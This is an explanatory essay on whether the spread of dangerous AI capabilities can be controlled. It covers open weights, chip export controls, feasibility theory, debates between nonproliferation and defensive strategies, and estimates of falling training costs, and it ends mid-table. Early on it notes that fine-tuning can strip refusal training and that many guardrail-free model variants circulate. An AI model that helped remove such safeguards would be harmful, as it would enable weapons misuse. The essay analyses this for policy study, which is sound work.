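# Technical, political and self-inflicted obstacles to controlling the spread of dangerous AI

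## What it means to control the spread of AI, and three reasons given why it cannot work

Controlling the spread of artificial intelligence means limiting who can obtain a given AI capability. A capability is something a system can do for its user, such as finding unknown flaws in software or guiding a novice through the production of a pathogen. Researchers also use "control" to mean keeping an AI system obedient to its operators, which is a separate problem.

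Governments have long tried to limit the spread of fissile material, chemical precursors and dangerous pathogens, a policy called nonproliferation. In AI, the term usually refers to chips and the export controls on them, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes, but it can also cover trained models, algorithms and data. Many people doubt that nonproliferation can work for AI at all, but they have different reasons, which call for different responses.

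### Models, weights and online services

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, describes training as repeatedly adjusting the weights until the model makes fewer mistakes. In practice, a finished model is a set of files containing these numbers. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its files costs almost nothing, which is much of the reason the spread of AI is hard to control.

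Developers give outsiders different degrees of access to a model. Many offer an application programming interface (API). The customer's program sends a request over the internet to a model running on the developer's or a cloud company's machines, and receives only the answer. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API by training it further on their own examples. The customer never holds the weights, so the developer can log requests, refuse some of them, close an account, or repair a flaw for every user at once.

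In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", but most releases leave out the training code and data. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on private hardware, study it, retrain it and pass it on without the developer knowing. Retraining can also remove safeguards, so that a model trained to refuse questions about weapons will answer them. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosts thousands of variants with every guardrail deliberately removed.

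People who have a model's weights may still be unable to use them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. The risk of misuse at the frontier therefore comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The framework also describes release as one-directional, because a company can open a closed model at any time but nobody can close it again. Hosting sites can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find a copy saved or posted elsewhere.

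Restricting release also has drawbacks. Open weights let outside researchers check a developer's claims, let a hospital keep patient records on its own machines, and let speakers of smaller languages adapt a model that no company would adapt for them. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, since any other AI is a service on a company's terms.

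### How a capability spreads

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to others, and it can happen by four routes. One is independent development, in which another team trains its own comparable model. At the frontier this takes a great deal of data, specialist labour and computing power, although the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls over time.

Open-weight release is a second route, and theft is a third. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights, but leaks have happened. *AI governance challenges part 3*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), recounts that Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites against Meta's terms. The last route is distillation, which means training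 one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It works even when the stronger model's weights never leave its developer's servers.

The first developer has much more influence over some of these routes than others. It decides whether to publish its own work, but a rival laboratory can train its own model without the developer's permission. The developer can make theft and distillation harder, but may not be able to stop a skilled and patient opponent from doing either.

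### Where a control can act

Controls can apply to chips, training, weights, release or use. Chips are the most tangible of these. Only a few companies can make the advanced processors on which large models run, and these chips can be counted and inspected. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that governments should treat such chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient, owners would report resales, and inspectors would compare inventories with the chips actually in the building. A chip's firmware could shut it down if it were found in the wrong country.

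A government could also restrict training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists this as a way to limit proliferation, since a model that nobody has trained cannot leak. Once a model exists, its developer can guard the weights against hackers and disloyal staff. Release controls are rules about which models a developer may publish. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. Controls on use include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking customers' identities before giving them access to sensitive functions.

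Controls on use depend on an intermediary between the user and the model. Tse and colleagues found that many standard safety protocols assume the developer can gate access, monitor use or roll back a release, and publishing a model's weights removes those powers. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers the extreme case of a model capable of causing a catastrophe whose weights are public. If the model is small enough to run on a computing cluster that no authority monitors, preventing people from using it could become effectively impossible. According to the paper, such a model would very likely be small enough, given the size of today's frontier models.

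Even then, some control may still be possible through hardware, at least for large models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* similarly argues that, under most plausible treaties, anyone trying to automate banned research with AI would need both a sufficiently capable model and unmonitored chips, so denying them either would be enough to stop them.

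### Three claims about why control fails

The technical argument is that controls would fail even if governments and companies seriously tried to impose them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *d/acc* (2025) that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. If he is right, controls on industrial chips can work only temporarily, because no government is going to license laptops. How long they would work depends heavily on the five-year figure, which Buterin offers as a rule of thumb and does not derive.

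The claim of political infeasibility is that controls could work, but governments will not adopt or enforce them. Alexander's essay, for example, argues that a campaign for a pre-emptive ban on open-weight models would use up all the political capital of those who worry about AI risk "and still fail", because the coalition on the other side is strong and sincere. This does not imply that a ban would be unenforceable. Alexander's claim is about what governments will do before a disaster, and he expects them to ban open weights in a panic soon after the first serious AI-assisted attack. Hendrycks and colleagues make a largely political argument against a different measure, a voluntary halt to AI development. They argue that militaries want the same hazardous abilities that would trigger the halt, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

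The claim of self-inflicted infeasibility is that controls fail because of avoidable choices, above all the choice to publish weights. For example, the short-lived US AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 brought the weights of the most advanced closed models under export licensing but exempted any model whose weights were already public. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a critical essay on the rule, shows that the exemption was deliberate, since the Commerce Department wrote that the benefits of publishing without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". Outside such rules, the developer alone decides whether to publish, and Transformer notes that no shared standards guide that decision.

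Much of the industry openly defends that choice. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reported that OpenAI and Google signed some days late and Anthropic did not sign. Microsoft (2026), another supporter, argued that American leadership requires an open ecosystem that "diffuses into every sector". For these companies, the purpose of the policy is to spread AI in general. A general case for openness does not answer the harder question of whether dangerous capabilities have to spread along with the useful ones.

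The distinction matters because the best use of effort depends on which of these claims are true. If controls are technically hopeless, money spent on enforcing them will at best delay the spread, and it makes more sense to build defences, such as faster vaccines and better-secured software, that help society withstand misuse and recover from it. If the obstacle is political, the tools exist, and the task is to persuade legislators, voters and foreign governments to support them. If the damage is self-inflicted, the people to influence are the few executives who decide whether to publish the next model and the officials who write the exemptions.

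Confusing these claims leads to bad advice. Thousands of unguarded models are on Hugging Face because their developers decided to publish them, so their presence doesn't prove that control is technically impossible. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and expect too much from one laboratory's decision. Persuading a laboratory to withhold its weights achieves little if several others can soon train an equivalent model and one of them will publish it.

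### Nonproliferation or decentralized defence

The dispute reflects a strategic choice between keeping dangerous capabilities scarce and preparing for a world in which they are common. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes a leading case for scarcity. Hendrycks and colleagues begin with a test for any technology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. If it helps defenders more than attackers, it should spread widely. If it favours attackers and the harm could be catastrophic, states should limit it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider limits debatable if the harm would stay local.

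They put AI systems able to engineer weapons of mass destruction in the restricted class. An engineered pathogen copies itself while scientists look for a treatment. An attacker needs only one vulnerability, and power grids and water systems often run software that goes unpatched for years or even decades because the machinery cannot stop or the vendor no longer exists.

The strategy aims to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small pariah states, not from China, which is a more limited goal than the comparison with uranium might suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues call information security strong enough to stop a superpower implausible. It would take years of extreme effort and drive away the foreign researchers on whom American laboratories rely. Evidence that a rival state can steal a model therefore does little to refute their proposal, far less than evidence that a terrorist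 group can download one would.

Buterin argues for the other course. He set it out in a 2023 essay and developed it just over a year later in *d/acc*, which stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack and do not require giving more power to a central authority. His examples include indoor air filtering, early detection of epidemics through wastewater, vaccines that local facilities can make from open instructions, and software whose security can be mathematically proved.

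Buterin has two main objections to relying on restriction. The first is that central authorities may be the source of the danger. He considers militaries the likeliest creators of a disastrous superintelligence, and safety rules normally exempt them. The second is that restraint is unstable, because whoever cheats most successfully gets ahead. He counts nuclear nonproliferation as a success so far, but says that such strategies "cannot work forever".

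That is a weaker claim than "cannot work", and Buterin supports some controls. He would start with legal liability for harm. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. To allow this, industrial AI chips would stop running unless they received new signatures every week from three international bodies, and no one could authorise one chip without authorising all of them. He regards both measures as stopgaps that allow time for defences to develop. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls such a period an adaptation buffer.

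The two positions are therefore closer than their slogans suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues would let defensive technology spread freely, and Buterin would restrict hardware in an emergency. They disagree about how long a restriction can last and whether defences will be ready when it ends. There is little evidence on the second point, since Bengio and colleagues report that most measures to build resilience against AI are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation. The unpatched water system is an especially hard case for Buterin, because a control that lasts five years does not protect it if its operator needs ten to replace the software.

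## How to tell "cannot" from "will not" and "chose not to"

The technical, political and self-inflicted claims are easier to define than to tell apart in what people say. Someone who says "nobody can stop open-weight models" may mean any of them. The same ambiguity arises when a critic dismisses a proposal, such as open borders or an end to world poverty, as infeasible. Over the past two decades, some political philosophers have tried to work out what "infeasible" means, and their distinctions apply to AI with little adjustment.

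### Hard and soft constraints

Much of the discussion starts from Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* (2012), which calls a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if someone could bring it about. The paper separates whether anything rules the outcome out, which has a yes-or-no answer, from how likely the outcome is if somebody tries to achieve it, which is a matter of degree. Hard constraints settle the first question, while soft constraints affect only the second.

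Lawford-Smith's *Understanding Political Feasibility* classes the laws of logic and nature as hard constraints, along with some temporary limits, such as the absolute size of a construction project's budget. Soft constraints, such as the economic system, political institutions and culture, make a reform more likely to fail, but people can gradually weaken them. Silva's *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (2019) gives the example of American health care. Britain and Switzerland have cheaper and better systems, and the United States has the resources to build one. Silva attributes the lack of such a system to political culture and vested interests, which persuasion and bargaining could in principle overcome.

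One hard constraint in AI is that nobody can delete a file from a disk they cannot find. Software companies' opposition to a licensing law is a soft constraint, however strong it looks in a given year. A shortage of trained chip inspectors is a hard constraint this year but a soft one over five years.

The political theorist David Wiens objects that this division is too neat, because money, institutions and public motivation are finite too. Silva replies that some of these limits can be hard and others soft, but he concedes that two outcomes may each be achievable alone but not together. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, calls this a question of co-feasibility. For example, a government that could either police chip exports or inspect data centres may not have the staff to do both. Alexander's warning that a campaign against open weights would use up its backers' political capital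 is the same kind of claim.

Feasibility also depends on whose action we are considering. Lawford-Smith defines an outcome O's degree of feasibility as P(O | max A), the probability of O given the best action open to any agent. The formula assumes that the agent acts, so the agent's own reluctance does not lower this probability, but other people's reluctance does because it is part of the situation in which the agent acts. In her example, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift North Korea's restrictions on emigration, but not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because Kim would have to lift the restrictions first.

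A model release has the same structure. The company that trained the model can easily withhold the weights by doing nothing. A foreign government that wants them withheld may barely be able to achieve this, because the company's wishes are an obstacle. When the weights are released, it can therefore be true that the company chose not to prevent it and that the government could not.

### Would they succeed if they tried?

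*Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood, 2007) introduced the idea of measuring feasibility by the agent's chance of success if they try, because neither possibility nor likelihood gave the right answers. No law of nature prevents a person with no medical training from successfully operating on a brain, but nobody would call it feasible, since they would almost certainly fail however hard they tried. A lazy father is very unlikely to get up on Saturday morning for his daughter's hockey game, but going is still feasible because he would get there if he tried.

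Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, applies a similar test to politics. On his definition, people can do whatever they would tend to succeed at if they tried and did not give up. He imagines Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the roadside and says he cannot bring himself to stop. Bill is deeply selfish but has no phobia or compulsion, and nobody would accept his excuse. Estlund then imagines more and more people making the same plea, until they might include every human being. Each case is the same as Bill's, so he concludes that the number of people making the plea makes no difference.

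If no government ever forbade publishing a dangerous model's weights, that would not prove that governments were unable to forbid it, even if their reluctance had deep causes.

The test has critics. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood describes a case in which the swimmer Michael Phelps has such a severe phobia of jellyfish that he cannot even try to save someone drowning among harmless ones. The test counts the rescue as feasible because he would succeed if he tried, and many people find that wrong. In *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, Wiens makes the more general objection that the test leaves out whatever keeps agents from trying, which people's ordinary judgements of feasibility often take into account. In *Reply to Wiens* (2015), Estlund defends his view that people can be able to do what they cannot bring themselves to do. Someone who only wants to forecast whether a control will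 hold does not have to settle this dispute, but the forecast does have to account for obstacles to trying.

A more serious difficulty is that the test applies only to someone who can try. Lawford-Smith gives the example of a vineyard whose grapes will soon rot. A fruit-pickers' union could bring in the harvest, but scattered individuals, most of them unwilling to work together, could not, because they have no way of making a joint decision. She therefore counts organised groups as agents and excludes crowds. Southwood thinks this may leave out too much, since many political questions are about whether disunited people can unite.

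Failure to agree on an AI treaty is hard to classify as "cannot" or "will not" because the United States government or a company can try to do something, but "the world" cannot. Rival governments may each be willing to restrict their own developers if the others do the same, and the agreement can still fail because of the mutual suspicion that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. This problem is neither a simple lack of will nor technical infeasibility, although better verification technology might help to solve it.

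Southwood also lists common errors in judging feasibility. People call a proposal infeasible because they think it unlikely or wrong. They also judge a more demanding proposal in its place without noticing. Someone who says that a carbon-neutral economy is infeasible may have shown only that it is infeasible without higher petrol prices. People can easily make the same mistake about AI by treating evidence that no control can keep a capability secret for ever as proof that none can keep it from criminals for three years.

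### When unwillingness is a fact to plan around

A practical planner may answer that if governments are certain not to act, a strategy that relies on them will fail, even if they could have acted. Philosophers discuss this problem through the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used in an influential 1986 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the original case to a 1978 essay by Holly Goldman, now Holly Smith.

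In the encyclopedia's version, someone asks the professor to review a graduate student's paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees and never writes the review, the student will get no offer. The professor is able to write the review, but if she agrees to do it, she won't.

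Possibilists say that she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to her. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say that she should decline, because agreeing would lead to the worst result. Their position looks contradictory, since they also hold that she ought to agree and then write the review. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they reply that she could still do everything she ought. She should decline only because she would not write the review if she agreed, so if she did agree and write it, that reason would no longer apply.

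Estlund takes neither side, but he grants the planner's main point. A principle can be sound even if people will never live up to it, but he considers a proposal to set up an institution worthless if it ignores how people will behave. An AI treaty that every major power signs and none enforces could be worse than no treaty, if hospitals and software companies relied on it and put off securing their systems.

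It still matters who is making the prediction. Southwood points out that a journal editor may reasonably decide not to send Procrastinate a paper because he will not review it in time, but it is different for Procrastinate to turn down the request for the same reason. Similarly, an official in Brussels may have to take the habits of the US Congress as given, but a senator who says that Congress will never act is partly predicting his or her own vote.

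### Two probabilities

Both the planner's forecast and the philosophers' test have a place in a simple calculation. A control can hold either because enough actors tried to make it hold or by luck without such an effort. If luck is rare enough to ignore, then:

P(control holds) = P(enough actors try) × P(it works, given that they try)

A control is politically infeasible when enough actors are unlikely to try it, and technically infeasible when it is unlikely to succeed even if they do. If, for illustration, the chance of enough actors trying is 0.1 and the chance of success if they do is 0.6, the control holds with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Most of the 94 percent chance of failure comes from too few actors trying. If political change raised the chance of enough actors trying to 0.5, the control would hold with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, even with no improvement in the technology.

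If the original numbers are swapped, so that enough actors try with probability 0.6 but the control works with probability only 0.1, the product is still 0.06. Yet even if everyone were certain to try, it would rise only to 0.10. Political effort cannot raise the product above the probability that the control works, so that probability is worth estimating separately. A record of failure does not show what it is if few governments have seriously tried the control.

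The calculation depends on how trying is defined. A licensing office with six employees and one with six hundred are both attempts, but they have different chances of success. Anyone who estimates the chance of success therefore has to state how much effort they are assuming. The chance of success may also affect the chance that anyone tries, since people are less likely to attempt something they expect to fail.

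Publishing a model's weights lowers the second factor, the chance that even determined governments could keep the model's capability from others. Suppose the factors are 0.5 and 0.6 while only one company has the model, so that a control holds with probability 0.30. After the company publishes the weights, the second factor might fall to 0.05 and the product to 0.025. A more dangerous capability may exist only in the company's next, unpublished model, where the second factor can still be 0.6. That factor might fall a little because outsiders can learn from the published model, but even at 0.5 the product would be 0.25, ten times the figure for the released capability.

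A past choice can therefore become a technical fact. Brennan and Southwood discuss an example borrowed from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in which Adams promises at noon to meet Brown at six, but at five goes to a cinema 65 minutes away from the meeting place. By 5:45 it is pointless to advise him to be on time, and a sensible friend would tell him to telephone and apologise. He is still to blame for missing the meeting, and he is still able to keep his next appointment. In another version, he misses the meeting through no fault of his own because he slips at 4:55 and breaks his leg. A developer is in roughly that position if a skilled thief steals its weights despite serious precautions.

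Feasibility varies so much with the circumstances that anyone who claims a control is infeasible should specify who cannot achieve it, over what period, and what would count as success. Lawford-Smith's account already requires the first two. The standard of success is just as important, because a control that cannot prevent a capability from spreading may still delay it or reduce the number of people who obtain it. "AI cannot be controlled" leaves out all three, whereas "The US government cannot keep Chinese laboratories more than a year behind the best American models" includes them, and events could prove it wrong. That claim could also be true even if a similar claim about keeping terrorist groups five years behind were false.

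### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation

One of the most careful arguments against AI nonproliferation is *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It defends the view in their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, where they argued that AI would affect jobs slowly because companies must first build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulation. Attackers don't face these delays, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse depends instead on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares.

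Narayanan and Kapoor are replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market but thinks that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it responds to harms that are only anticipated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for those harms, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. They would allow such measures, but only with a stronger justification.

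Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation begins with the lack of a physical bottleneck. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, so controls on them were at least somewhat enforceable, though enormously expensive. The core techniques for building AI, by contrast, are well known. This is a technical claim, and it is convincing for copying an existing model but less so for training a frontier model, which requires large numbers of advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapoor consider export controls on chips a modest and debatable measure, but far less effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible.

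They also argue that adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months. This claim is partly technical, because it depends on what rival engineers can do. It is also partly political, because the delay depends on how strictly governments enforce chip controls and how freely companies sell access to models that rivals can distil. An observed gap reflects the present level of effort, and a serious effort might produce a different one.

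Narayanan and Kapoor's next premise is that the public is at most a few months behind the frontier, because of open-weight models and widely available API access. This obstacle is self-inflicted for a company that publishes its weights, and political for a government that could forbid publication at home but does not. For a government facing a foreign publisher, it is a soft constraint that may be very hard to change. API access is easier to reverse than publication, because the seller can withdraw it. They recognise that both open weights and API access could be restricted, and say that true enforcement would require it.

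Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to what that enforcement would involve, which is a judgement about whether it is worth doing. Governments would need continuing authority over which models anyone may release, and might soon control what research people may publish. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of such powers where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model or limit the movement of researchers between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the powers to grow, because AI will not be the last digital technology with dangerous uses. They cite as a precedent a bill introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any information about bomb-making online, although the version that passed was much narrower.

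Saying that a policy would restrict liberty too much is different from saying that it is impossible. Southwood rejects definitions of feasibility based on an option's drawbacks for a related reason. People drop an infeasible option from consideration, but an option with serious drawbacks may still be the best available. Someone who believed that AI could help a terrorist cause a catastrophic pandemic might agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about everything licensing would involve and still want it.

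Their case is stronger, though, as an argument that control would sacrifice too much than as a claim that control is impossible. Mild controls respect liberty but delay the spread by only a few months, while controls strict enough to last would give the state lasting power over research and publishing. This dilemma fits Hamlin's notion of value feasibility, in which a society that treats a certain degree of freedom as non-negotiable rules out some outcomes that its resources would allow. Resolving it would take a control that is both narrow and lasting, not just proof that strict licensing would work. One candidate is the ban that Hendrycks and colleagues propose on publishing models with an expert virologist's skills, since it would leave most models unrestricted. It is less clear that such a ban could last without the wider powers that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

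Their remaining premise is that the American state has become bad at ordinary policymaking, after decades of accumulating veto points and procedures. This political obstacle mainly hinders their own remedy, which is for the government to invest in resilience, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find their security flaws with AI and improving the screening of synthetic biology orders. They admit that this requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the record is poor. The executive branch, by contrast, can restrict a few companies on its own authority. By their own account, then, the government is less likely to make a serious attempt at resilience than at nonproliferation.

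They also treat two predictions about government differently. They accept that state power will grow and plan around it, but they treat the expected neglect of resilience as a fault to correct. A planner might reply that Washington is like Professor Procrastinate, and would agree to a resilience programme but never carry it out.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that even a half-finished resilience programme does some good. A hospital that secures its systems is safer whether or not the next one does the same. Nonproliferation, they argue, is more brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and one breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could undermine it. The history of software security offers some support. For years, anyone could download automated tools that found vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match. Defenders benefited, partly because they had deeper access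 to the systems they were testing. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

The same evidence is less helpful for biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to distribute than a software patch. The argument there relies on the difficulty of the later steps in an attack, such as buying materials, getting access to equipment and acquiring practical skill. Governments can make each of these steps harder without restricting AI.

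Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some controls can cause a useful delay. They think that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. They doubt only that any acceptable control can keep a capability out of general reach. The value of that delay depends on their estimate of "a few months", which could change with the cost of training and the choices of the companies that publish.

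## The falling cost of reaching a given capability

The strongest technical argument against controlling AI is that training a model to any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper. Chips do more computation per dollar every year, and researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. A control that relies on the ability being expensive therefore has to cover smaller and smaller companies, and eventually private individuals. The argument would apply even if no model weights were ever stolen or published.

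*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the cost of reaching a given capability falls. Training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of the fall came from hardware, since the computation that a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms contributed more, halving the computation needed for that accuracy every nine months from 2012 to 2022.

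Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money spent on training computation, f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, so reaching a given performance costs less, which they call the access effect, and a given sum buys more performance, the performance effect.

They illustrate this with a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual, each on a constant budget. At first none of them can train a model with a given capability, X. As efficiency improves, the large developer can do so first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the large developer has a much better model, with abilities the other two lack. It stays ahead, although the others gain each of its abilities before long.

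Although any given model becomes less expensive to match over time, the leading developers' budgets are growing, and the best model costs more each year. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI.

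The leaders' advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves accuracy. A lead may also do little to help defenders. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

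In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the most advanced systems at any given time, such as how many countries can train them. Those systems need enormous computing clusters, which a government can find. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid or make smallpox in a garage. It gets harder to meet every year, because the machines that can reach that level become smaller and more common. Toner thinks export controls on chips can realistically serve frontier targets, but are useless for stopping anyone from stacking eight chips in a basement.

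Toner asks readers to imagine that a small nuclear weapon required less and less uranium, at lower and lower levels of enrichment. Inspectors could begin by watching mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspection regime would become both more invasive and less effective. Nuclear technology has not developed this way, but she thinks AI is doing so.

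Her argument complicates the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists but not from China. This is easier at first because terrorists are much weaker opponents than a superpower. But the danger from terrorists comes from a fixed level of capability, so stopping them gets harder over time as the cost of reaching that level falls.

The same problem affects rules that ban training above a set amount of computation. *The Closing Window* points out that regulators would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved, and that such rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. It concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well.

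### How fast the cost is falling

For several years, the usual estimate was that the computation needed for a given ability fell about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three such estimates. Epoch AI had found that the computation needed halved every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed fourfold, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found about threefold. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because *The Price of Progress* measures the computation needed to run a model, not to train one.

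Newer estimates are higher and much less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho reviewed the evidence and gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. He added that his answer might be different on another day. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025). For each level of ability, the paper finds the models that reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. A weighted average of the lines gives a sixtyfold fall in computation each year, and the median gives about sixteenfold.

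MIRI's method is the most relevant to diffusion because it tracks what latecomers need to catch up. But Ho warns that such trend lines are often fitted to only a handful of points, and some have given absurd rates, as high as 30,000-fold a year. Companies seldom disclose how much computation they used. Tests also become too easy within a few years, and developers can tune models to score well on them.

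*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured improvement in algorithms between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, a switch to the Transformer design for neural networks and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more at larger scales. Ho reports that the Transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 compared with the older design in a training run of 10^15 operations, and by a factor of 26 in a run thirty times larger. If this pattern holds, small developers gain less from new algorithms than large ones do, and measured progress could slow if the leaders' budgets stopped growing. However, the evidence is thin, because the experiments used at most 10^18 operations and the paper extrapolates to 10^23.

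Ho thinks better training data explains much of the rest. Some of this data is text that stronger models generated, so a latecomer who relies on it needs access to such a model. The leaders therefore have some control over how far the cost of catching up falls.

### How long before anyone can download it

Cost estimates indicate when somebody could train a model, while the open-closed lag measures how long it takes for a capability of closed models to become available for download. Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

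To get this figure, Epoch AI combined many tests into a single index. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This method favors open models, because they count as having caught up if they come out ahead in at least 5 percent of statistical resamplings. Requiring a strictly higher score lengthens the lag to six months.

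The true gap may be even longer, because leading companies do not always release their best models and open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

Open models may lag closed ones by a different amount in a specific dangerous skill than they do in general. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, the best open model, GLM-5.2 from Z.AI, matched closed models that were four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the attack result as the weaker evidence, and the simulated networks had no active defenders.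 Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of studies, gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3 in October 2026. The two groups used different tests, so the higher figure does not show that the gap has widened again.

A downloaded model is more dangerous if ordinary people can run it. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one high-end gaming chip costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and about twelve when users compared models' answers. Epoch AI assumed compressed weights and fairly short exchanges, and cautioned that developers of small models may tune them to particular tests. Even so, Buterin's rule of thumb that a laptop takes five years to match a supercomputer looks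 slow for running AI models, though not necessarily for training them.

Falling training costs alone cannot explain a lag of four months. If costs fall threefold a year, training gets only about 30 percent cheaper in that time, and if they fall tenfold, a little over half. Capabilities become downloadable so quickly because specialised AI companies follow close behind the leaders and publish their models. If those companies stopped publishing, everyone else would have to wait until they could afford to train a comparable model themselves.

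### How much time a control can buy

Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability costs $100 million today, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it costs $100 million / r^t. With r = 3, the cost after four years is $100 million / 81, or about $1.2 million.

Suppose a control makes training ten times more expensive for anyone it targets, perhaps by forcing them to buy smuggled chips. The cost still falls threefold a year, so it takes log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years, to fall back to its level before the control. The delay is the same for a group with $50 million as for one with $50,000. The table shows how the delay changes with the rate at which costs fall.

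| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after four years, no control | Time until $1 million is enough, no control | The same, with a tenfold control | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
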